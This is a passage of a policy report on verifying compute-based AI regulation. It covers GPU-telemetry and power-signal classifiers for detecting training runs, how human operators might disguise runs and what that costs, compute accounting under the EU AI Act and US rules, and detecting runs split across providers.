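| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier was easy to fool before it was refitted on disguised examples. Afterward, it caught an average of 95.2 percent across the 18 families of disguise from the first four rounds, and 92.2 percent with the two from round five included. These averages can mislead because they count each family equally, while an evader will pick the one that works best. Detection stayed below 90 percent for five of the 20 families.

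In the fifth round, the evader could study the inner workings of the round-four classifier and got past it up to 94 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. After they refitted it on the other disguises, it still detected the hardest family only 43 percent of the time. That family used a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of an existing model and is very different from a training run above a legal compute threshold.

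The results with several GPUs are more relevant to large runs and much better for the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips, which gives the evader one more thing to hide. But they tested only four families of multi-GPU disguises, all from round four, before the evader knew how the classifier worked.

Disguising a training run also slows it, because the chips spend part of their capacity on the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this is not economically viable at frontier scale, but they give no figures for how much each disguise slowed the work. A government with spare chips might accept a modest delay that a company in a hurry might not.

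### More detailed readings and untrusted machines

A provider could take more detailed readings from the chip. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, a diagnostic tool that counts operations and memory traffic for each small program that runs on a GPU. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) checks whether the model used for inference is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims, rather than detecting training. This works because the amount of arithmetic depends on the number and width of the model's layers. A customer who pays for a large model could use such a check to find out whether the provider has substituted a smaller one.

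Collecting the extra detail adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, according to Rahman and Tajdari, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. No provider could do this continuously on a customer's training job. A brief spot check might be tolerable, but the provider would learn something from the readings about the size of the model, which many developers keep secret. To tell only whether a chip is training, a provider could use once-a-second telemetry, which adds much less running time and is probably less intrusive.

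Both methods assume that the readings are genuine. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues assume instead that neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. They point out that someone who controls the host can reset, suppress or forge the chip's counters. They propose sending the GPU small computing tasks and timing the answers, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with other work or has passed the task to another machine.

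They describe four kinds of task. One asks the GPU to find an input x for which a scrambling function H gives a result below a target:

H(x) < target

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average, so the checker can set the amount of work by choosing the target. The checker confirms the answer with a single calculation. The second task is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so using more processors does not speed it up. The third is multiplying large matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI work, and the fourth tests whether data is in the chip's own memory. The checker adds fresh random numbers so that the operator cannot prepare answers in advance. It then compares the average response time over many rounds with a limit.

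These tests can show that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators, not proof, and acknowledge that some of the tasks use considerable power. The tests could still expose a GPU that is reported as idle but responds slowly. A cloud provider that controls its own machines would learn less from them than from ordinary telemetry, and running them would take capacity away from the customer.

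### Most flags could be false

A classifier with 98.2 percent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 harmless jobs and 100 training jobs, and the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured apply to whole jobs. The classifier wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the harmless jobs, or 306, and correctly flags 98.9 percent of the training jobs, or about 99. The share of flags that are right is

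true flags / (true flags + false flags) = 99 / (99 + 306) ≈ 24 percent

Only about one flag in four is correct, compared with 97.4 percent in the experiment. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the base rate (the share of examined jobs that are training) is lower here than in the experiment, where it was more than 60 percent.

The size filter that Heim and colleagues propose changes the base rate in the provider's favor. Suppose that only 60 of the 10,100 jobs use enough connected chips to matter, and that 20 of these are training. The provider can also ask the 60 customers what they are doing. If 18 of the 20 training customers say so, it can accept their word and use the classifier only on the remaining 42 jobs. With invented job numbers and the same error rates, the results are:

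| Jobs that the classifier examines | Harmless | Training | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10,000 | 100 | 306 | 99 | 24% |
| Large jobs only | 40 | 20 | 1.2 | 19.8 | 94% |
| Large jobs not declared as training | 40 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 62% |

Most of the improvement comes from the size filter, and the small training jobs it excludes are outside the scope of a law on large runs. Declarations lower the share of correct flags from 94 to 62 percent, because customers who honestly declare their training are no longer flagged. But the provider has about three flags to investigate instead of 21, and each contradicts the customer's declaration.

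Declarations help honest customers, but the classifier must still find those who conceal their training. The two customers who did so are also the most likely to have disguised it, so the 98.9 percent figure is too optimistic for them. At the 43 percent that Rahman and Tajdari measured for the hardest disguise, the provider would expect to catch about one of the two.

Rahman and Tajdari measured these error rates on 30-second windows, so applying them to whole jobs is a simplification. A 30-day job contains 86,400 non-overlapping windows. If 3.06 percent of them gave false alarms, a harmless job would trigger about 2,600, so a provider cannot report every customer who triggers a single alarm. It could instead flag a job only when most of its windows look like training. That would remove scattered errors, but some harmless jobs may resemble training throughout, and observing them for longer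 would not help. The experiment, whose runs used five minutes of GPU time on average, does not show how common such jobs are.

### From eight GPUs to a real data center

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, all in a single node, whereas GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000. They expect, plausibly, that large runs will remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. But the connections between nodes differ from those inside a node, and nobody can measure the effect of that difference using only one node.

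They also ran the workloads themselves rather than observing a commercial provider's fleet. They list several common kinds of work they left out, such as inference services shared by many users and the processing of large datasets. These harmless jobs could set off false alarms, so the false-alarm rate in a working data center may be higher or lower than 3.06 percent.

The categories of ordinary training they list do not include reinforcement learning, which developers use to refine models after the main training run. Typically, the model produces many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights according to the grades. Producing the answers is inference, so a job of this kind can alternate between inference and training even when the developer is hiding nothing. The law would need to specify whether the whole job counts as training before a provider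 could tell whether its classifier had labeled it correctly.

All nine GPU models came from Nvidia. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own telemetry, so a provider would have to repeat the work for them. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a common programming framework, and did not test what an evader could do with custom low-level code. Detecting a run that a customer has split between providers also depends on this kind of classifier, because each provider must first recognize its part of the run as training.

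The results also depend on readings that have not been faked. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the operating system that reads the chip. That assumption fits many rented machines, but it fails for bare metal ones and when the developer is also the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs, and that no improvement to the classifier would then help. The verifier would need tamper-resistant readings from the chip, or its own power meter.

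## Measuring from outside when the operator is not trusted

A developer that runs its own data center controls the readings from its chips and could fake them. A government checking another country's compliance with an agreement would have the same problem at every site in that country.

A verifier that does not trust the operator can use its own instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes sensors that measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions from outside the chip. The operator's software never handles these measurements. The operator can still alter the signal by changing what the chips do, but this usually makes the training slower or less efficient. So far, the measurements come from single chips, and the results for whole data centers come from simulations.

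### A probe on one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current without touching the wire, around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200. They recorded five seconds at a time, at about 10 million samples a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 samples a second, so a cheaper, slower instrument might be enough.

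Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth hid brief updates to a small part of the model in a long stream of inference. It caught that disguise only 48 to 88 percent of the time. They then added a rule that flags the brief drop in current during an update, which raised detection to at least 98 percent because the surrounding inference could no longer mask a single update.

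The classifiers may not work as well on other workloads. The inference in these recordings was all prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, with no decoding, in which it generates the answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using the same type of chip. One labeled all the legitimate prefill as training, while the other classified nearly all of it correctly but missed a training run hidden beside inference.

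### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier can avoid this problem by learning what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discussed using signatures of chip activity for verification, and Kimpson tested the idea on the current supplied to one H200. He recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, ran a small language model, trained it or did non-AI work. He treated idling, prefill and decoding as the declared work.

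Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to five-second windows of only declared work. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a window as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. He then set the alarm level so that 5 percent of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it.

The forest was fitted without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including windows of training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training he had placed between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. With so little inference in the test,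 the true rate during decoding could be as high as six false alarms an hour, which would overwhelm a verifier monitoring thousands of chips.

The method also depends on the reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier makes while the operator controls the chip. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. When he left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would notice at once. When he used idling to set the alarm level but not to fit the forest, the level rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of trouble.

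An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the reference recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 legitimate windows used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. It would still have passed a test in which the verifier runs known training on the chip, because it flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings, spread them over several sessions and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared workload. In a rough check, a monitor using references from a single day flagged 29 percent of ordinary decoding on other days.

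An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI jobs. It also flagged a training job that threw away every update and so produced no model. The method therefore seems better suited to a site that serves a few known models than to a public cloud, where the verifier would have to record each new kind of work customers bring.

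### The rhythm of training in a building's power supply

Attaching a probe to every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with 100,000 of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for training in the combined power draw of a rack or a whole building in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They had no power readings from a real data center, so they tested detection on simulated readings.

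In the simulation, all the chips in a large training run compute at the same time for 55 to 80 percent of each iteration, and power drops by about 30 percent while they exchange results. An iteration takes about a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because servers add and remove users' requests at every step.

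The rhythm of training drifts because each iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. Overheating or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A simple test for a signal at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. L is the logarithm of that strength relative to the median for the frame. The tracker then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency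 per frame, that has the highest score:

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) / number of frames

Subtracting the steps penalizes jumps between random peaks but still lets the path follow a drifting rhythm. The algorithm finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths without trying them all, by extending the best partial paths frame by frame. Some path will always score highest, even when nobody is training, so the tracker raises an alarm only if V exceeds a level that 1 percent of simulated recordings without the large run would exceed. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

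At this false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the tracker caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, even with the strongest drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low phases of a one-second iteration largely cancel out and detection falls to 32 percent. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second.

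### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator can disturb the rhythm on purpose. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to do this, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration defeated the tracker in most recordings. Developers often combine the results of a fixed number of small batches of data (eight in these experiments) before each update of the weights. To evade the tracker, the operator picks a different number each time, so the iterations vary in length. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, and by design it should not slow the chips.

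However, the model learns less from the same amount of data. In a standard approximation, an update based on B small batches achieves this share of the progress that unlimited data would allow:

progress = B / (B + N)

N measures how noisy the updates are. Kimpson and colleagues estimate it at about 14 small batches in their experiment. An update that uses 8 batches makes 36 percent of the possible progress, and one that uses 64 makes 82 percent. The evader's largest updates use eight times as much data as an 8-batch update but make little more than twice the progress.

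Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model of 30 million parameters to measure how much extra computation it takes to hide training. The most effective version needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, and another version needed 267 percent more. Tuning the training settings for the evader reduced the 93 percent to 81 percent. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, so the extra computation needed to hide their training could be quite different.

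A frontier training run lasts weeks, so the verifier can combine evidence from many recordings. For each one, it calculates p, roughly the share of recordings without the large run that score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30 percent. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. This keeps the chance of ever accusing an innocent operator below 0.1 percent, provided false alarms in different recordings are independent.

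With this rule, the verifier caught 87 percent of the best-hidden runs within a day. Nearly all of the rest would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring, because their scores were too close to those of ordinary inference. For the version that required 267 percent more computation, the verifier caught every run within six hours.

### Why a rhythm is not proof of training

All these detection rates depend on how realistic the simulated power traces are. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of the simulation from an earlier model of how AI workloads affect the electricity grid, and that model's settings come from published measurements. They devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If inference in a working data center is more regular than they assume, there will be more false alarms. They plan to test the method on real training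 across many GPUs but do not yet have the equipment.

The tracker detects a periodic schedule, so it may also flag servers that only process prompts or run a model over a large set of test questions. Kimpson and colleagues tried to solve this with classifiers that used more features of the signal. These still labeled five kinds of non-training work, including inference with requests that arrived in regular waves, as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. If the rules permit small training runs, those could also set off the alarm.

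An operator could also hide the rhythm with batteries that charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while the chips calculate. The meter would record a steady load and training would not slow down, though the batteries cost money and wear out. A data center may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid, so their presence is not evidence of cheating. The verifier could put a second meter on the batteries, or between them and the chips, where the rhythm would still be visible.

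Power readings are even weaker evidence of how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the computation an operator could hide, but that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known operating conditions.

### What each sensor gives away

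Physical signals from a chip can reveal more than a network's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a network's weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way some language models divide work among their parts. Neither probe study tried to recover weights or text, but both probes sampled faster than Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor.

A building's power meter is much less intrusive. Two to twenty readings a second are too few to show a network's individual layers, and the signals of thousands of chips blend. A competitor who saw the readings could still learn when a large run began and ended, how long each iteration took and how much power the site used.

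A network tap can reveal less to the verifier, even though the tap itself handles the customer's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic in and out of a data center. The gateway hashes the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing this.

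Cankaya and colleagues have designed this gateway but have not built it. It is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building, so it would not directly detect a hidden training run. The operator would also have to store all the traffic for as long as the verifier might ask for it. In the main version of the design, the gateway sits where traffic is already decrypted, so unlike a power meter, it has access to the traffic's content.

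| Sensor | What the verifier receives | What it could reveal about the customer | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on a chip | 200,000 to 10 million readings a second in the two studies | Type of work, timing of updates, possibly the model's design | Up to one probe per chip, inside the servers |
| Power meter for a building | At least two readings a second | Dates of large runs, length of an iteration, total power | A few meters on the supply lines |
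| Network gateway | Hashes and the time of each | Timing of traffic, or its content if someone compromises the gateway | Gateways covering all outside connections, and a secure facility for checks |

The verifier may not need to take the raw readings off site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the logs on site while the owner supervises, as nuclear inspectors do. The inspectors could then leave with only a list of alarms, but they would need to store the recordings somewhere in case the operator disputed an alarm.

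### Who installs and guards the sensors

In the studies by Kimpson and his colleagues, the verifier owns the meter or probe and the operator cannot tamper with it. In practice, the operator may reasonably fear that the device contains hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, and the verifier may reasonably fear that the operator will alter it. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine. The operator could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and keep them off the internet. The verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts, seal the devices in cases that reveal tampering and inspect some of the seals.

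These precautions are easier to apply to a few meters than to many thousands of probes. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, but measuring each chip precisely could require changes to the servers. One sensor per rack would be a compromise, though less precise than measuring each chip. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably also require the regulator to monitor the site continuously.

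Even a perfectly secure meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could power chips through a hidden cable or from an unmetered backup generator. Inspectors would have to look for these, and could check whether the building gives off more heat than the metered power would produce.

For domestic rules, a company that already manages the power supply, such as a partner in Anthropic Direct, could host the meter. It could give a regulator access to the supply lines without touching a chip. But it depends on the developer for rental income, so the regulator would still need to own the meter and inspect the seals itself.

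## Counting the computation, including when a run is split

Power readings put only a loose limit on how much computation a site has done. A cloud provider can make a closer estimate, because it knows which chips each customer rented and for how long. Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a workload or customer has used, and a law that applies above 10^26 FLOP cannot work without it.

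### Two formulas, and who has the figures

The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization (the share of that speed they achieve) and the running time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If training achieves about 40 percent of this, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. For a customer with 100,000 H100s:

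100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The other formula turns the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token into a total:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

It applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

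The provider has three of the four figures in the hardware formula from its billing records, but has to estimate utilization. Ordinary telemetry is of limited help, because the standard "utilization" reading on an Nvidia chip is the share of time that any program was running. A chip can show 100 percent while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic it could. The customer can work out the true figure by timing its training steps. Only the customer has the number of parameters and tokens.

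A provider that knows nothing about utilization can still calculate an upper limit on the computation by assuming the chips ran at peak speed. For the 29-day run, that gives about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the upper limit is below the legal threshold, the provider needs no further information. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the provider cannot see which format the customer's code uses. To be safe, it would have to double the upper limit.

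Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison of the two formulas. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's report of hardware failures during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, those chips would have done 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth less than the first figure. The 54 days may not cover the whole run, which would explain some of the difference.

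The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Developers may choose either but must keep a record of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. A cloud provider that must guess utilization could easily miss that target. If it assumes 40 percent and the customer achieves 25 percent, its estimate is 60 percent too high.

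### Capacity and use

Some rules limit how much computing power a customer can access, whatever the customer does with it. US export controls measure this capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of computation used with the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, TPP is closer to the car's top speed.

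A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips sets a limit of 12 million TPP, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This is the capacity of about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about one year to reach 10^25. A capacity limit and a training-run threshold can therefore cover very different customers. A firm with 2,000 H100s is over the TPP limit even if it only runs a chatbot, while a firm with 700 is under the limit but could pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

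| Measure | Who has the figures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, such as TPP | Provider | Customers who could carry out a large run, before they start | How long the chips run, and for what purpose |
| A customer's total computation | Provider, for its own chips | Heavy use over time, even on a modest cluster | Whether the work was one large run, many small ones or inference |
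| Computation of a single training run | Customer; the provider can estimate it | Runs above a legal threshold | Large runs split into parts that nobody adds up |

### Warnings before the threshold

A customer's total computation grows gradually, so a provider can see it approaching a threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. An H100 does about 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours.

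A customer with 100,000 H100s uses 2.4 million chip-hours a day. It would trigger the 50 percent warning after about two weeks and the 80 percent warning on day 23, leaving the provider six days before the customer reaches the threshold. Egan and Heim want the provider to finish its identity checks by then or cut off access. If the provider took the cautious approach of assuming the chips run at peak speed, the first warning would come on day six.

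Egan and Heim expect few surprises, because customers usually have to negotiate orders for thousands of chips with a sales team, which tells the provider about them in advance. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. The warnings would mainly be useful for a customer in between who keeps adding chips during a project.

A company that only serves a chatbot from 10,000 H100s would trigger the warnings too, since it would use 69 million chip-hours in about 290 days. The law would also have to specify the period over which the provider counts, because any busy customer will eventually cross a threshold if the count never restarts. Egan and Heim estimate that even a company that mostly trains models may use two to four times as much computation in total as the training run itself, since developers refine a model through repeated attempts.

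### What counts as one run

Which of these attempts count as part of "the run" depends partly on the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training computation. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They leave out test runs and later refinement. The EU's AI Act uses a cumulative count that also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic (machine-made) training data.

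Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would go further and count everything a developer spends on a project before the finished system, with a few exceptions. The choice of definition can decide whether a law applies. Here is an invented project, in units of 10^25 FLOP, under a threshold of 10:

| Activity | Amount | Final pre-training only | With synthetic data and refinement | Whole project |
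|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| A failed run | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Synthetic data from another model | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Final pre-training run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **8** | **13** | **20** |

The provider's billing records give 20, and nothing in them reveals how to divide it up.

Failed runs are easy to classify when the developer resumes from saved weights, because the earlier computation contributed to the finished model. If the developer discards the weights and starts again, none of that computation is used to produce the finished model, although the staff may have learned a lot from the failure. Casper and colleagues would still count discarded work, because they worry that developers could otherwise leave large parts of a project out of the total.

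The second formula does not fit reinforcement learning, because the developer may train on only some of the answers that the model writes. Suppose the developer keeps one answer in ten. Writing each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so a token used for training takes 10 × 2 = 20 FLOP per parameter to produce and another 6 to train on. The chips therefore do 26 FLOP per parameter, of which the formula counts only 6. The hardware formula includes all of this work, but only if the provider counts the chips that generate the answers as well as those that update the weights.

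In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted budget of $6 million for its model V3 left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They would count the computation used to train the teacher, as would the European Commission's draft guidelines, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would not. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the final guidelines count a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one. A cloud provider cannot by itself apply a rule that depends on the teacher, because the teacher may have been trained years earlier on another company's machines.

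Fine-tuning another firm's model raises the opposite problem, because counting the original model's training could make a small company responsible for a very large total. A firm that adds 10^23 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B ends up with a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would leave out of the count models that anyone can download for free, except perhaps those the developer itself released shortly before starting the project. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have treated a fine-tuned covered model as a new one if the fine-tuning alone used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

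A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula for dense models overstates its computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count, in line with the total that Rahman cites, but 6 × 10^25 with the larger one, which would put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call for standard methods partly because computation is hard to count for complex architectures. The hardware formula avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the model's architecture.

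Casper and colleagues recommend that developers file an itemized report with a description, a calculation and a total for each activity. Developers could exempt work done purely for safety, such as testing for national security risks, but would have to justify this. The developer could use such a report to explain how it divided up its computation, and the cloud provider could check its own records to confirm that the items, including the exempt ones, add up to roughly what the developer used. The provider would not have to decide what counts as one run, and the developer could not easily leave out a large item.

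### Detecting a run in several parts

This check fails if the provider does not know that several jobs or accounts belong together. US law makes structuring a crime in banking, and a law on training runs could do the same, but somebody would still have to detect it. Emmanouil Seferis and Tim Fist propose a method in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). It consists of a simple test for each job and a procedure for adding jobs together:

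1. The provider asks the customer what a job is for. If the customer says that it is training, the provider accepts this.
2. For every other job, the provider compares three figures with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between nodes. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed their limits, "potentially training" if only one or two do, and "non-training" if none does.
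3. It collects a customer's possible training jobs over a period and adds up those that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and then combinations of both kinds.
5. If the combined computation or the combined speed exceeds a limit, the provider marks the customer for inspection. It repeats this for every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last.

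The limit on total operations for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, or the method would leave the parts of a split run out of its sum. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, compared with the legal threshold of 10^26. If a customer runs three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations in succession, the method adds them up to 1.2 × 10^26 and marks the customer for inspection.

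The limit on speed depends on how long a developer would wait. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months training a frontier model, because competitors would overtake it. They would set the limit so that a run below it takes at least three years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, or some 2,600 H100s.

They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that each records the hardware, running time, network speed and volume of data for every job. They also assume that all these providers verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs with one another or with a central authority. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that providers already collected most of the technical data, but the sharing hardly exists.

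Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real or simulated workloads. They instead reason through three ways to evade it: splitting a run into successive jobs, disguising it as other work, and splitting it into parallel jobs. Successive jobs do not evade the method because their computation adds up to the same total. Disguising a run can add activity but cannot reduce the computation that the training needs. The parts of a parallel run must regularly exchange large amounts of data, and the provider can measure that traffic. The method would fail only if the parts could be trained almost independently, and Seferis and Fist do not think anyone has shown this at frontier scale.

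The arithmetic behind the arguments about successive jobs and disguises is convincing, provided the identity checks work. The method also depends less than a classifier does on recognizing the pattern of training. However, it produces many false alarms. A developer that trains five unrelated models in a year would look the same as one that splits a single run into five, and a big inference service could exceed the limits by itself. Seferis and Fist accept this because only a few companies can afford runs of this size and inspectors could look at each case. But those companies would probably be under inspection most of the time, so exceeding a limit is best treated as a reason to ask for an itemized report.

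The argument about parallel jobs is weaker than it was when Heim and colleagues described large runs as confined to one place. Developers now have an ordinary reason to connect several data centers, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centers. An exchange of data is therefore a good reason to count two jobs together, but not to suspect the customer of hiding anything, although Seferis and Fist treat a training job that exchanges data with the outside as suspicious.

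### Matching customers between providers

Suppose three providers each host 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training for the same customer. The total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but each provider sees only its own share. Kryś and colleagues expect such parallel structuring to be hard to detect unless providers share information, and they think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

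The simplest solution is for every provider to report large jobs to one authority, which adds them up. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer codes instead of legal names. Each customer's code would have to be the same at every provider and cover all companies under the same owner. Somebody must be able to link each code to a real company, so the codes mainly protect customers against leaks, not against the authority.

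Providers could also compare their lists directly. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a family of methods that let two parties find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. It is not enough to scramble the names with a public function and compare the results, because so few companies rent this many chips that a provider could scramble every likely name and look for matches. One standard method adds a secret number on each side:

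1. Provider A turns each customer's identifier x into a number H(x) with a public function and raises it to a secret power a. Provider B does the same with its own customers and a secret power b. Both work modulo a large prime number, which makes the secret powers impractical to recover.
2. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. They compare the two lists. A customer of both providers appears as the same number on each, because

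(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a

The other numbers reveal nothing useful about who the remaining customers are. The providers can then send the chip-hours of the shared customers to a regulator, which adds them up.

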